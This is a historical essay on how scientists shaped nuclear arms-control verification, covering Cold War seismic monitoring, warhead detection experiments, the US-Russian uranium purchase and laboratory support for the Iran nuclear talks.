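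Velikhov had needed permission after all, and so did the Americans. DeWind's contacts in the Reagan administration helped get the equipment through export controls. But when Soviet seismologists came in November 1986 to choose sites in Nevada, the administration would not let them visit unless they also watched an American nuclear test and a demonstration of the administration's preferred method of measuring yield, which used a cable buried near the bomb. The Soviet side declined, and the team had to choose the sites from documents. In *Tom Cochran (NRDC), 1995*, Cochran told Spencer that the NRDC threatened to sue over visas before the government gave way. The Nevada stations began work in early 1988.

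### What the stations changed

On 8 August 1986, thirty days after the first station was installed, the House of Representatives voted to cut off money for all but the smallest nuclear tests for a year. According to von Hippel and colleagues, the limit was 1 kiloton and applied only as long as the Soviet Union also refrained from larger tests. The House had never before adopted a binding halt to testing. NRDC reported that the project led to the vote because moderates such as Les Aspin saw the project as a sign that Soviet attitudes to verification were changing.

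The NRDC had an interest in claiming credit for the vote, but a large popular movement for a nuclear freeze had been lobbying Congress since the early 1980s, and the explosion at the Chernobyl reactor that April had alarmed the public about nuclear energy. The stations probably won some votes, since they weakened the standard argument that the Soviet Union would never allow monitoring on its soil, but it is impossible to say whether they decided the outcome. House and Senate negotiators dropped the measure that autumn, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987. Congress did not force an end to American tests until October 1992.

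The scientific gain was also modest. Seismologists who took part told Amramina and Pilipenko that specialists already knew most of the results. For example, one evasion scenario was to set off a bomb during an earthquake, and von Hippel had shown Gorbachev a 1979 recording from Norway in which an earthquake near Alaska hides an explosion of about half a kiloton in Kazakhstan. Filtering out everything below about 3 vibrations a second removes most of the earthquake and makes the explosion stand out. The recording does not show what kind of explosion it was, and von Hippel's accounts differ. Von Hippel (2013) calls it chemical, and the 2026 article calls it a nuclear test.

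The stations stood 200 to 300 km from the test site, and the team later put the instruments in boreholes about 100 metres deep, away from surface noise. Amramina and Pilipenko report that the network could detect explosions of about 10 tons at the site and locate them to within 3 to 5 km. If a tester muffled an explosion by a factor of 70, as the Americans had with Sterling, a 700-ton bomb would produce the same signal as an unmuffled 10-ton explosion. But three stations could monitor only one test site. Cochran thought it would take about 25 stations to detect muffled tests of about a kiloton anywhere in the Soviet Union.

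The stations also supplied data for a dispute over the 150-kiloton limit of 1974, which the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of breaking. Seismic waves lose less energy in the rock under Kazakhstan than in Nevada, so an explosion in Kazakhstan produces a signal more than twice as strong as one of the same yield in Nevada. Under the American formula of 1959, a doubled signal meant a doubled yield, so a legal 100-kiloton test in Kazakhstan would look like an illegal 200-kiloton test. Specialists in both countries already knew this, and American seismologists such as Sykes had used it to argue that the Soviet Union was keeping to the limit. Soviet censors cut articles about the alleged violations out of Western journals, even those that defended the Soviet Union. The two governments examined the question in their official Joint Verification Experiment of 1988.

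The project also taught the Soviet participants about building instruments. Their institute reported in 1986 that American seismic equipment was well ahead of Soviet equipment in technology and readiness. The institute worked with a design bureau in Georgia to upgrade its own digital recorder, then shipped the recorder to one of the American stations and ran it beside the American equipment. The NRDC ran the project for four years and then handed it over to a government-funded consortium of American universities. The consortium placed its instruments next to the NRDC's, which allowed the government to say that it was not taking over the NRDC's stations.

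### A warhead off Yalta

Velikhov and Cochran next took visitors to places that American officials had described as threatening. In 1987 three members of the House toured the disputed Krasnoyarsk radar, which Cochran said was still a shell with no electronics. In 1989 a group visited a laser installation at Sary Shagan in Kazakhstan, which the Pentagon had presented as part of a Soviet missile defence. They found a 20-kilowatt carbon dioxide laser and some much weaker ones. An American weapons scientist who was shown the photographs called the lasers "toys". The United States was then testing a laser in the megawatt range.

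The most ambitious of these demonstrations grew out of a dispute in the START negotiations. American cruise missiles on ships and submarines could reach Moscow from the seas around Europe, and the Soviet Union wanted the treaty to limit them. American negotiators objected that nobody could tell a nuclear cruise missile from a conventional one without unacceptable intrusion. Sagdeev and von Hippel had been running a joint study of warhead detection since 1987, and Cochran and Velikhov agreed to test the claim on a real weapon.

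With Gorbachev's support, Velikhov borrowed the missile cruiser *Slava* for one day, 5 July 1989, while it lay off Yalta in the Black Sea. The navy had left one nuclear-armed cruise missile in a launcher. An American team under Steve Fetter measured the missile's gamma rays at close range with a germanium detector cooled by liquid nitrogen. The Soviet scientists flew a neutron detector called Sovietnik past the ship on a helicopter (Belyaev, Lebedev and colleagues, 2009, *The Black Sea Experiment*). From up to 70 metres away, it detected neutrons from plutonium-240, which splits on its own. On a pass at 30 metres, the signal was eight standard deviations above the background. Neutrons spread out as they travel, so the detector receives less than a fifth as many at 70 metres as at 30.

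One of the detector's builders told von Hippel that the Soviet navy had already used it from a helicopter to estimate the number of warheads on American ships. Von Hippel doubted that the US Navy would let a Soviet helicopter come so close, until someone showed him photographs of American sailors waving at it.

The experiment disproved the simplest form of the claim, since inspectors standing next to a launcher, or flying close by, could detect a warhead without opening the missile. It did little to settle whether a treaty limit could be verified, however, because the missile was above deck, the Soviet side had told the Americans where to look, and nobody was trying to hide anything. A warhead deep inside a hull, behind shielding or in a submerged submarine would be harder to detect, as would a uranium-based weapon, which gives off far fewer neutrons. Detectors on ships also could not find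 missiles stored on land.

START contained no verified limit on these missiles. In June 1990 the two sides promised to deploy no more than 880 each, with no way to check. In 1991 Presidents Bush and Gorbachev removed them from ships and submarines through parallel announcements. Cochran had earlier suggested much the same to General Colin Powell, who wrote back that it was impossible.

### Measuring past plutonium production

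The joint study also produced a way to check a country's nuclear history. In 1992 an Energy Department report questioned whether it was worth verifying the dismantlement of Soviet warheads when nobody knew how many there were. Finding out how much plutonium a country has ever made can narrow that uncertainty. All Soviet plutonium for weapons, and most of the American, came from reactors containing large blocks of graphite, which slows neutrons down. Uranium in the fuel absorbs some neutrons and becomes plutonium, while other neutrons from the fuel pass through the graphite.

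Fetter realised that impurities in the graphite keep a record of those neutrons. Boron is a convenient example. One of its isotopes, boron-10, readily absorbs neutrons and turns into something else, while boron-11 hardly reacts. The natural proportion of the two is known, so a laboratory can work out from a graphite sample how much boron-10 has gone:

fraction of boron-10 left = e^(−σΦ)

Here σ measures how readily the isotope absorbs neutrons, and Φ is the number of neutrons that have passed through each square centimetre. For boron-10, σ is about 3.8 × 10⁻²¹ square centimetres. If half the boron-10 is left, Φ is 0.69 divided by σ, or about 1.8 × 10²⁰. A reactor model then converts Φ into kilograms of plutonium. After decades of operation almost no boron-10 would be left, so analysts would use an impurity that absorbs neutrons more slowly, such as titanium.

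Pacific Northwest National Laboratory later tested the method and found it accurate, but no agreement has yet used it. It requires access to the reactor and its original graphite. It also gives only the amount of plutonium the reactor produced, so inspectors would still have to find out where the plutonium went.

### A conversation in a corridor

From 1990 to 1993 the NRDC and the FAS held workshops with Soviet and later Russian weapons scientists on what to do with surplus warheads. In 1991 Thomas Neff, an MIT physicist who had written a book on the uranium market and had once taken von Hippel's classes at Stanford, contacted von Hippel. Neff suggested that the Soviet Union, which was running out of money, could dilute its hundreds of tons of weapons uranium with uranium containing less of the explosive isotope and sell the result as fuel for power stations. Von Hippel invited him to the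 October workshop in Washington.

Neff made his proposal to Viktor Mikhailov, the Soviet deputy minister of atomic energy, in the corridor during that workshop. Mikhailov, a chain smoker, spent much of the workshop there because the organisers did not want him smoking in the meeting room. He had attended the 1986 Moscow workshop more or less incognito, probably to make sure that the seismologists did not come too close to the test site, and von Hippel thinks the experience helped open him to working with Americans.

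The resulting agreement ran from 1993 to 2013. Russia diluted 500 tons of uranium from about 20,000 warheads. The diluted uranium supplied about half the fuel for American nuclear power stations and earned Russia roughly $17 billion. No weapons treaty had achieved anything similar. After the conversation, the idea still needed support from Mikhailov's ministry, the White House and Congress, and Neff had to help rescue the deal more than once.

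### Did it depend on Gorbachev?

Sceptics can argue that these projects succeeded because Gorbachev wanted them to. He had stopped the tests, and he let the seismologists stay and approved the loan of the cruiser. Von Hippel knew at the time that the reformers were using him to give their proposals foreign support. He suspects that they asked him to address Gorbachev because "Chairman of the Federation of American Scientists" sounded like the head of all American science. Cochran told Spencer that under Gorbachev the NRDC had better access to Soviet decision-makers than to American ones. This access came through Velikhov, who lost his influence when Boris Yeltsin took over.

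The objection is convincing for Kazakhstan and the Black Sea, because an earlier Soviet leader probably would not have allowed either experiment. It is weaker for the talks on missile defence, because the Soviet leaders of the 1960s were not reformers and scientists still helped to change their policy. That change took about eight years, and both governments had other reasons to sign an agreement.

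Even with Gorbachev's support, the seismic network could not have been built in six weeks without people who were ready to do it. Velikhov could turn to von Hippel in Copenhagen because they had been meeting since 1983. Private money was just as necessary, because Evernden was willing to go but worked for a government agency. These judgements rest largely on the memories of the participants, who naturally think their work mattered, but the 1986 documents confirm how quickly the project moved and who paid for it.

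Cochran found cooperation increasingly difficult after 1993, partly because the two governments had their own programs and no longer needed private groups to arrange access for them. Today the difficulty is that the governments in Beijing, Moscow and Washington have not welcomed ideas from independent scientists, as von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran acknowledge. They advise young scientists to build international networks anyway, since few people in 1985 predicted what Gorbachev would do.

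## How scientists advised treaty negotiators

Von Hippel briefed Gorbachev on the conclusions of scientists' conferences in 1986 and 1987. In his Columbia University interview, he recalls that a New Jersey newspaper then asked whether he would also meet President Reagan. He said he would, but doubted that Reagan was interested. American scientists who wanted to influence their own government's negotiating position usually needed a government post or a seat on one of its advisory bodies.

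### Ways into government

Scientists advised the government most directly through the White House. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in 1957, Eisenhower revived a committee of 16 scientists who reported directly to him, according to Palladium's *When Elite Physicists Advised Washington*. Two members, Hans Bethe and I. I. Rabi, pressed him for a test ban. Under Kennedy, the physicist Jerome Wiesner played a key part in the ratification of the 1963 test ban treaty. *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research* (Bridger, 2011) describes how President Nixon dismantled the whole advisory system after a handful of advisers publicly opposed his plans for missile defence and a supersonic airliner. Its replacements drew more on people from the military and industry, and presidents often expected them to approve decisions already made.

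Summer studies let the government use academic scientists without hiring them. A few dozen people, mostly physicists with security clearances, spent two or three months on one large defence problem. The major studies listed in Holbrow's *Scientists, security, and lessons from the cold war* were about bombers, submarines and propaganda rather than arms control, but they exposed two problems that verification advisers would also meet. First, the question could be too narrow. In 1948 the director of Project Lexington let his scientists consider only whether a nuclear-powered aircraft was feasible, not whether it made sense. They said it was feasible, and the Air Force ran a development program until 1961. Second, the sponsor could reject the answer. The Air Force refused to accept the report of Project Vista, a 1951 study that favoured small nuclear weapons for the Army. All copies were destroyed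 or disappeared into the Pentagon, and secrecy prevented the scientists from telling anyone else what they had recommended.

JASON, founded in December 1959, made the summer study permanent. Its founders were young physicists who had planned to form a consulting company. Herbert York, the Pentagon's head of research, gave them $250,000 (about $2.7 million in 2024 prices), and they joined a non-profit institute that worked for the Defense Department. Members chose who could join. They heard classified briefings each spring, picked which problems to work on, and met for six weeks in the summer. A panel of senior scientists, about three-quarters of them well-known conservatives, protected the group from attacks on its members' politics.

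Some of JASON's early work was on detecting nuclear explosions underground, under water and in the upper atmosphere. Palladium credits this work with giving the government the confidence to sign the 1963 treaty. This is plausible for the explosions that the treaty banned, but those were the easier ones to detect. During the Vietnam War, JASON designed a system of sensors to find enemy supply columns, and its independence did not protect it from the protests that followed. Protesters painted "war criminal" outside one member's house, someone set fire to another's garage, and many members quietly left. JASON survived, and its 1995 study of the comprehensive test ban was probably its most useful work for arms control.

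Unlike these bodies, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which Congress created in 1961, employed people to work on arms control every day. One of its early leaders recalls, in a piece published by the American Foreign Service Association, that it recruited from foreign affairs, defence and science, and that some of its hardest work was inside the American government. Physicists often came through personal contacts. Charles Zemach, a theoretical physicist, joined after his colleague Sidney Drell encouraged him, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Charles Zemach*. Edward Ifft, who has a doctorate in physics, served early in his career on the delegations for SALT and the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. He later represented the State Department in the START and comprehensive test ban negotiations, according to the European Leadership Network's *Edward Ifft*.

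### Geneva, 1958

In the summer of 1958, governments tried to have scientists settle the technical questions before the diplomats met. Experts from eight countries, four from each bloc, spent seven weeks in Geneva working out how to monitor a test ban. James Fisk of Bell Telephone Laboratories led the Western side, and the geophysicist Yevgeny Fedorov led the Eastern side. They agreed on a network of 160 to 170 control posts on land and about ten on ships. They estimated that the network would leave 20 to 100 earthquakes a year that nobody could tell from a 5-kiloton underground explosion. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of events that remained suspicious.

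Eisenhower offered to open treaty negotiations the day after the experts finished. But their estimates for underground tests relied on a single explosion, and American tests in October 1958 showed that small explosions were harder to identify than they had thought. Washington wanted to revise the design, but Moscow treated the experts' report as a settled agreement and refused to discuss the new data for most of 1959. Both governments had turned a provisional scientific estimate into a negotiating position within weeks, so any correction looked like bad faith.

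The two delegations also differed in makeup. Fedorov's included a senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin, who later led the Soviet side in the treaty negotiations. The Western governments sent mostly scientists to what they regarded as a scientific meeting. Americans noticed the same difference a decade later in SALT, the talks on limiting long-range missiles. In ADST's *At the Negotiating Table for SALT* (2020), a diplomat recalled that Washington treated the talks as very technical, while Moscow mainly wanted recognition as an equal. An analysis in the U.S. Senate's *International Negotiation* made the same contrast. The diplomat credited the 1972 breakthrough to Henry Kissinger, the president's national security adviser, and Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador.

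### Three inspections or seven

By early 1963 the negotiators were arguing about how many times a year each side could send inspectors to investigate suspicious tremors. Khrushchev offered three and Washington asked for seven. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and treaty language, but the number came to symbolize the dispute. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that no technical expert had produced either figure.

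A simple model shows why seismology could not have settled it. It assumes that a country has a certain number of doubtful events each year, some of them illegal tests, and that inspectors choose which events to inspect at random.

| Doubtful events a year | One illegal test: chance of a visit with 3 inspections | With 7 | Five illegal tests: chance of visiting at least one with 3 inspections | With 7 |
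|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15% | 35% | 60% | 92% |
| 50 | 6% | 14% | 28% | 55% |
| 100 | 3% | 7% | 14% | 31% |

Seven inspections are better than three, but the number of doubtful events matters at least as much. Real inspectors would do better than chance because they would pick the most suspicious events, but they might visit the right area and fail to find the hole. Even with exact figures, someone would have to decide whether a 28% chance of a test site being visited was enough to deter the Soviet Union, or whether a few small secret tests would matter.

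In her history of the politics of nuclear verification, which Daley summarises, Nancy Gallagher argues that scientists can say how small an explosion the instruments can detect, how often they raise false alarms and how much it costs to evade them. Politicians then decide how much of the remaining risk they can accept. Research still influenced how many inspections Washington requested. It had asked for as many as 20 in 1961, then lowered the number partly because Project Vela Uniform's research suggested that fewer Soviet earthquakes would look suspicious.

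The last gap, between seven inspections and three, was more about politics. Kennedy needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, and many senators distrusted any ban. Khrushchev regarded inspectors as spies. In December 1962 he wrote to Kennedy that an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had told a Soviet diplomat that two to four inspections would be enough. Dean denied it. Khrushchev believed he had already made the concession needed for an agreement, and was angry when the Americans asked for more. The treaty that the two governments signed in August 1963 did not ban underground tests, so it needed no inspections.

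Gallagher also describes how opponents used real uncertainty to block a ban. A large cavity could muffle a test, but whether this would help a cheat depended on geology, on digging the cavity and on keeping radioactive gas from leaking out. Opponents emphasised the assumptions most favourable to the cheat and treated any remaining possibility of cheating as disqualifying, while supporters emphasised how difficult the scheme would be and what would happen to a government that was caught. Both sides made technical claims, but neither side's standard for judging the risk followed from the physics.

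An opponent could reasonably reply that the burden of proof should fall on the treaty's supporters, because an undetected test could not be undone. But that argument also has to consider how much a cheater would gain. Someone who asks only whether evasion is possible will nearly always be told that it is, much as Project Lexington's scientists found that a nuclear-powered aircraft could fly.

### Measuring a Soviet explosion

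The United States and the Soviet Union both accepted the 150-kiloton limit in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty and disagreed only about how to measure explosions. The Soviet Union wanted to use seismometers far from the test site. The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit and insisted on measuring with a cable in a second shaft beside the bomb.

Seismic estimates of yield vary because explosions transfer energy to the rock unevenly. Averaging several tests reduces this error, but it does not reduce the error that came from applying a Nevada formula to Kazakhstan. The American formula of 1959 implied that this second error doubled the estimated yield, but it could be larger. In the formula that Soviet scientists proposed in 1959, magnitude rises by only two-thirds of the logarithm of the yield, so an explosion must be 2^(3/2), or 2.8, times larger to double its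 signal. With that formula, a doubled signal would make a legal test of 100 kilotons look like one of 280 kilotons. Later formulas have slopes between the Soviet one and the steeper American one.

With the cable method, engineers lower an electrical cable into a hole parallel to the one that holds the bomb and tens of metres away. When the bomb goes off, the shock wave crushes the cable from the nearest point upwards. Electrical pulses sent down the cable reflect from the crushed end, so the equipment can track the shock's progress. A larger explosion drives the shock faster through the same rock. The method avoids the uncertainty about how seismic waves travel to distant stations, but the analyst must know the properties of the rock nearby, and an unusually shaped bomb chamber can also distort the result. The host must announce the test and let foreigners work beside the bomb, so the method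 cannot detect a secret explosion or help to verify a complete ban.

The administration said that its cable was accurate to about 30%, while seismic estimates could be wrong by a factor of two. If 95% of estimates fall within these ranges, a legal test of exactly 150 kilotons would produce a seismic estimate of 200 or more about one time in five, but a cable estimate that high only about one time in sixty. With seismometers alone, a government that tested close to the limit without exceeding it would often appear to have violated it. Stating the error rate therefore helped the Soviet case as much as the American one, because it showed how many apparent violations to expect from a country that complied.

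In 1988 the two governments agreed to test both methods together. In the Joint Verification Experiment, the United States exploded a bomb in Nevada on 17 August and the Soviet Union exploded one in Kazakhstan on 14 September. Scientists from both countries measured each explosion. The cable provided an independent measurement of the yield in Kazakhstan, which seismologists could use to check their formula for that site. Gronlund concludes that the experiment showed seismic verification was effective.

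Gronlund also credits the idea to von Hippel, Velikhov, Sagdeev and especially Cochran, and says it is no overstatement that a few scientists were responsible for the treaty's ratification. Von Hippel claims less credit in the Columbia University interview, where he describes the experiment as the work of the two countries' weapons laboratories. He isn't sure whether Velikhov was involved, though his interviewer believes he was. He also calls the experiment a solution to "an artificial problem" that the Reagan administration had created. Seismologists had already explained why the Soviet tests looked too big, and the administration had demanded an intrusion that Moscow seemed certain to refuse, but Gorbachev's government agreed to it.

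The private scientists probably deserve some of the credit, because their unofficial seismic stations had already shown that the Soviet Union would accept foreign instruments. But only governments could put a measuring cable beside a bomb. The demand for cable measurements was useful even if the administration made it to delay the treaty, because the measurements gave seismologists the calibration they lacked. In 1990 the two sides signed a new protocol that allowed both seismic and cable measurements of planned tests above 50 kilotons. The Senate approved the treaty that September by 98 votes to none, sixteen years after Nixon had signed it.

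### The Group of Scientific Experts

Other seismologists had been preparing for a complete ban since 1976, when few governments expected one soon. That year, at Sweden's suggestion, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts to design an international system for exchanging seismic data. Governments nominated the members, who came from both blocs and from neutral countries. Two Swedish scientists, Ulf Ericsson and then Ola Dahlman, chaired the group throughout, and Frode Ringdal of Norway was its scientific secretary. Its mandate was limited to how to collect and share data, and governments kept the decisions about whether to ban tests and how good monitoring had to be. This limit allowed American and Soviet seismologists to keep working together through years when their governments weren't negotiating a complete ban.

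The group tested its designs in three international trials:

- In late 1984, 37 countries exchanged measurements from about 75 stations. They sent only summary figures, such as the time and size of each signal, over the telegraph network that weather services used.
- In the spring of 1991, 34 countries exchanged the recorded waveforms themselves, so that analysts could examine each other's evidence. Four centres, in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Washington, processed the data in parallel.
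- In January 1995 the group began running a global system around the clock, with a single data centre near Washington. Some stations transmitted continuously, and others supplied data when the centre asked for them.

The last trial ran while diplomats were negotiating the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, so they could see how such a system worked in practice. The treaty's seismic network follows the same design, with 50 primary stations that send data continuously and 120 auxiliary stations that send it on request. The data centre in Vienna adopted methods and software from the prototype. The group designed only the seismic part of the treaty's monitoring system.

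Unlike the experts of 1958, the group had time to find its mistakes while no treaty depended on its design. Its members also learned to trust each other's data by working with them for years. Daley, who seeks lessons for AI agreements, takes the group as evidence that joint testing can come before political agreement. He calls it an imperfect model because it took two decades and could rely on existing arms-control institutions. The group also needed data that governments would share. Seismologists already exchanged earthquake records, and a seismogram reveals little about a bomb's design.

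Although the treaty was well prepared, the US Senate rejected it in 1999. Von Hippel asked Senator Pete Domenici, whose state was home to Los Alamos and Sandia, why the Republicans had all opposed it. Domenici replied that the majority leader had made opposition a matter of party discipline. According to von Hippel, the laboratories had by then accepted a ban because the government had promised them generous funding to maintain the weapons without testing.

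### James Timbie's job

James Timbie, a physicist who was a student at Stanford when von Hippel taught there, worked on nuclear negotiations for 44 years. He began at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, moved to the State Department in 1983 and stayed until 2016. According to the Berkley Center's *James Timbie*, he played a central role in negotiating the INF Treaty and START and was the lead American expert in the Iran talks. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *James Timbie* also lists SALT and New START. In *Science Matters*, the abstract of a prize lecture, Timbie writes that such agreements must be both technically sound and politically acceptable.

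The purchase of Russian weapons uranium, which Neff had suggested to Mikhailov in 1991, shows what this meant in practice. The physics was simple, since Russia only had to dilute uranium from about 90% uranium-235 to 4 or 5%. Timbie (2004), in *Energy from Bombs*, recounts what he and his colleagues had to solve after that:

- American uranium producers had accused the Soviet Union of selling below a fair price. In 1992 the Commerce Department required importers to deposit 116% of the value of uranium from Russia and five other former Soviet states, which shut it out of the market. Officials negotiated an exemption for enrichment services from dismantled weapons.
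- Power companies buy natural uranium and its enrichment separately. The exemption covered only the enrichment, which was about two-thirds of the value of the diluted uranium. Russia went unpaid for the other third while an equivalent amount of natural uranium piled up in the United States.
- Ukraine wanted compensation for the material in 1,900 warheads that it was handing over to Russia. The United States advanced Russia $160 million to send Ukraine reactor fuel, and Russia repaid the money in diluted uranium.

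A first attempt to solve the payment problem required Russian and American companies to sell uranium jointly, but they made few sales. In 1996 Congress passed a law that gave Russia a growing share of the American market, from about 4% in 1998 to 37% in 2009. The law also relieved the American company that bought the uranium of a potential $4 billion debt to Russia, due in 2013. Because the debt covered about a third of the uranium's value, the whole purchase was worth roughly $12 billion at the prices the parties then expected.

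Physics training doesn't cover anti-dumping law, and a trade lawyer could have handled much of that work. Timbie was probably useful because he knew which concessions would leave the agreement's purpose intact. Every compromise had to keep the uranium moving out of weapons. Conversion started slowly, but he reported that Russia had met its target of 30 tons a year since 1999. The problems took years to solve, and an official who left after two years would have had to explain them all to a successor.

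A small group of permanent advisers can also become attached to its government's position. In the yield dispute, the most important corrections came from seismologists outside the negotiating team, who could publish their views. A government needs both permanent advisers like Timbie and outsiders who can tell it that it is wrong.

### The laboratories and the 2015 Iran deal

The United States drew on more laboratory staff in its talks with Iran than Cold War delegations had, and did so faster. Six powers wanted limits on Iran's nuclear program, especially on the centrifuges that enrich uranium. Klotz (2015), in *Testimony before the House Committee on Armed Services*, names nine laboratories and sites that supported the American delegation. According to NDTV's *In Atomic Labs Across US, a Race To Stop Iran* (2015), thousands of staff worked on Iran, and Oak Ridge had a secret replica of Iran's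 plants with real centrifuges that Libya had surrendered.

The main technical question was how long Iran would need to make enough uranium for one bomb if it broke the agreement. Specialists measure the effort in separative work units, the same units that set the price in the Russian contract. Making 25 kg of weapon-grade uranium from natural uranium takes roughly 4,800 units, and one of Iran's older centrifuges produces about 0.9 a year. The deal let Iran enrich with about 5,000 of these machines, so

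time needed ≈ 4,800 ÷ (5,000 × 0.9) ≈ 1.07 years

This leaves out the time Iran would need to rearrange its centrifuges and assumes that Iran starts from natural uranium. A stock of partly enriched uranium would shorten the work considerably, so the deal also limited that stock. The negotiators wanted the work to take at least a year. Before the deal, it would have taken two to three months, according to Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz's statement in the Los Alamos Daily Post.

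Late in 2014 the negotiators asked Livermore to reassess a proposed layout for Iran's main enrichment plant. Argonne refined Iran's proposal for redesigning the reactor at Arak so that its new core would produce no pure weapon-grade plutonium. The negotiators needed some answers within hours. When they asked whether the centrifuges at Iran's underground Fordo plant could be used to purify elements for medicine, an Oak Ridge team worked through a Friday night and reported on Saturday that they could. The laboratories also checked each other's answers.

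During the talks, a scientist would sometimes empty a bowl of chocolates onto the table and rearrange them to show the Iranians how a site might look. Over dinner in Vienna, scientists and diplomats worked out the idea of turning the Fordo plant into a research centre, which let Iran say it was still open and the United States say it was no longer a threat.

Klotz told Congress that the Iran nuclear deal rested on sound technical analysis, but he was an official defending his own administration's agreement. The laboratories could estimate and explain how long Iran would need to make enough material for a bomb, but their calculations could not settle whether a year's warning was enough, or whether limits that expired after ten or fifteen years were better than none. The analysis did not prevent President Trump from withdrawing from the deal in 2018.

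In June 2026, the US government again sought advice from the laboratories while trying to end its military conflict with Iran and reach a new nuclear agreement. Citing Axios, Salem (2026) reports in *Trump's envoys visit Oak Ridge nuclear experts for advice on Iran* that two of the president's envoys consulted about 100 specialists at Oak Ridge on enrichment limits, the disposal of Iran's nuclear material and verification. Some of the specialists had already travelled to Oman with the envoys for the talks that preceded the fighting.

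## What the programs achieved and why the supply of experts shrank

Nobody can say how many of the specialists whom President Trump's envoys consulted at Oak Ridge owed their careers to the training programs of the previous sixty years, or which treaties would have failed without people like them. There is no comparable Cold War without the programs. The available evidence consists of counts and a few cases that show roughly what the experts added.

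### People, posts and methods

Most programs have published how many people they trained but little about what those people did next. Some of the best career figures are for the Berkeley-led consortium. *Securing the Future* (McAllister, 2026) reports that the consortium has supported 637 students since 2011 and that 306 of them (48%) went on to nuclear security jobs in government, industry or universities. Another 24% went into other industries and 15% to graduate school. The NNSA also runs a graduate fellowship with more than 750 alumni, about 85% of whom take jobs with ties to national security.

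These rates overstate the effect of the training. A student who applies for a nuclear security fellowship probably already wants to work in the field, and the figures leave out rejected applicants. "Ties to national security" could cover work ranging from weapons design to export licences, and neither program reports how many of its people verify treaties.

Counting high offices has a similar problem. Two Secretaries of Defense came from centres that Ford had funded, but one, William Perry, had run the Pentagon's research before he joined Stanford's centre, so Ford's money can hardly have made his career. The other, Ashton Carter, is a better example of the successors that Doty and Bundy wanted.

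Methods are easier to trace, because a treaty either includes one or doesn't.

| Method | Who developed it | Agreement that used it |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide seismic network | Group of Scientific Experts | Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, 1996 |
| Measuring yield by cable and seismometer | Weapons laboratories and university seismologists | Threshold Test Ban protocol, 1990 |
| Diluting weapons uranium for power stations | Thomas Neff, MIT | US-Russian purchase, 1993–2013 |
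| Estimating the time needed to enrich uranium for one bomb | US laboratories | Iran deal, 2015 |
| Dating uranium by its decay | Princeton | None yet |
| Reading past plutonium production from graphite | Steve Fetter | None yet |
| Information barriers and warhead templates | American, Russian and British laboratories | None yet |
| Zero-knowledge comparison of warheads | Princeton | None yet |

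The four unused methods were all meant for agreements that governments have not concluded, such as a ban on making more weapon-grade uranium or a limit on stored warheads. The fact that no treaty uses them is therefore poor evidence that the work was bad.

### Political will and ready methods

People who think political will decides these matters can point to the timing of the INF Treaty. In 1981 President Reagan proposed that both superpowers give up their land-based intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union refused, and its negotiators walked out of the talks in November 1983. Four years later a new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed a treaty that went further than Reagan's proposal, although verification technology had not changed much in between.

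Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* gives some of the credit to the 1985 Geneva summit, where Reagan and Gorbachev declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The declaration may have marked a change in relations, but the words alone cannot have done much, since the five recognised nuclear powers repeated them in January 2022, shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

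Technical experts still affected how well the INF Treaty worked. The treaty banned the SS-20, a Soviet missile with three warheads, but allowed the SS-25, which had one and travelled in a similar closed canister. American inspectors could tell the two apart by measuring the neutrons coming through the canister wall, and the two governments settled the details of this procedure after signing. Inspections began less than seven months after the signing. The weapons laboratories could supply detectors at short notice because they already employed people who knew how to build them. Without those people, Gorbachev would probably have signed anyway, but the Senate would have had less reason to believe the SS-20s were gone.

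By contrast, the US Senate rejected the comprehensive test ban treaty in October 1999, even though seismologists had spent twenty years preparing its network. The vote was 48 in favor and 51 against, and ratification needed 67. Better seismometers would probably not have won the other nineteen votes, because the Republican Party had made opposition a matter of party discipline.

The network was useful even so. Governments built most of the stations without waiting for the treaty to take effect, and the stations recorded all six of North Korea's declared tests. But nobody can demand an on-site inspection until the treaty is in force. According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), American and Chinese officials have met quietly this year to discuss American allegations that China has resumed testing. If the treaty were in force, the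 United States could have requested an inspection of the site.

Leaders can also sign a treaty and leave verification out. *Negotiating Stability* (Cortino, 2025), which draws on interviews with people close to the 2002 Moscow Treaty, reports that the United States and Russia originally intended to add verification. The talks stalled, and after the signing the two sides still could not agree on what verification should involve. Russia worried about how much intelligence inspectors could gather with cameras and other instruments. So political will was enough to get a limit of 1,700 to 2,200 deployed warheads without verification, at a time when neither side much feared that the other would cheat.

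The best evidence that verification methods matter is probably the 1963 test ban. Kennedy and Khrushchev both said they wanted to end all testing, but the ban they signed left out underground tests, which their experts could not reliably identify. Senate politics and Soviet fear of spies also contributed, so even here the effect of the missing method is hard to isolate. Political will seems to decide whether governments negotiate seriously, while the available methods have more influence on how much a treaty covers, how soon inspections can start and what its supporters can honestly tell a sceptical legislature.

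### The foundations leave

If this is right, experts are most useful when leaders suddenly want an agreement, but someone has to pay them during the years when leaders don't want one. Private foundations provided much of this money in the United States, and they began to lose interest when the Cold War ended. The Ford Foundation turned to social justice and education at home. This was reasonable in the early 1990s, when the superpowers were dismantling thousands of warheads and the danger seemed to be passing.

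MacArthur stayed much longer, putting about $460 million into nuclear security over three decades, or roughly $15 million a year for the whole field. Over time it added migration, refugees and sustainability to its security program, and in 2005 it ended its grants for individual research and writing. In 2015 it replaced its many small grants with a "Big Bet" of $100 million over five years to reduce nuclear dangers.

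The foundation's evaluators found in 2021 that the number of nuclear-armed countries and the number of weapons had not changed significantly, and that the system of agreements was considerably weaker than in 2015. They could not see a clear path from the grants to the results the foundation wanted. MacArthur then ended the program with final grants, including $1 million to Princeton, which had received more than $18 million from the foundation since 2001.

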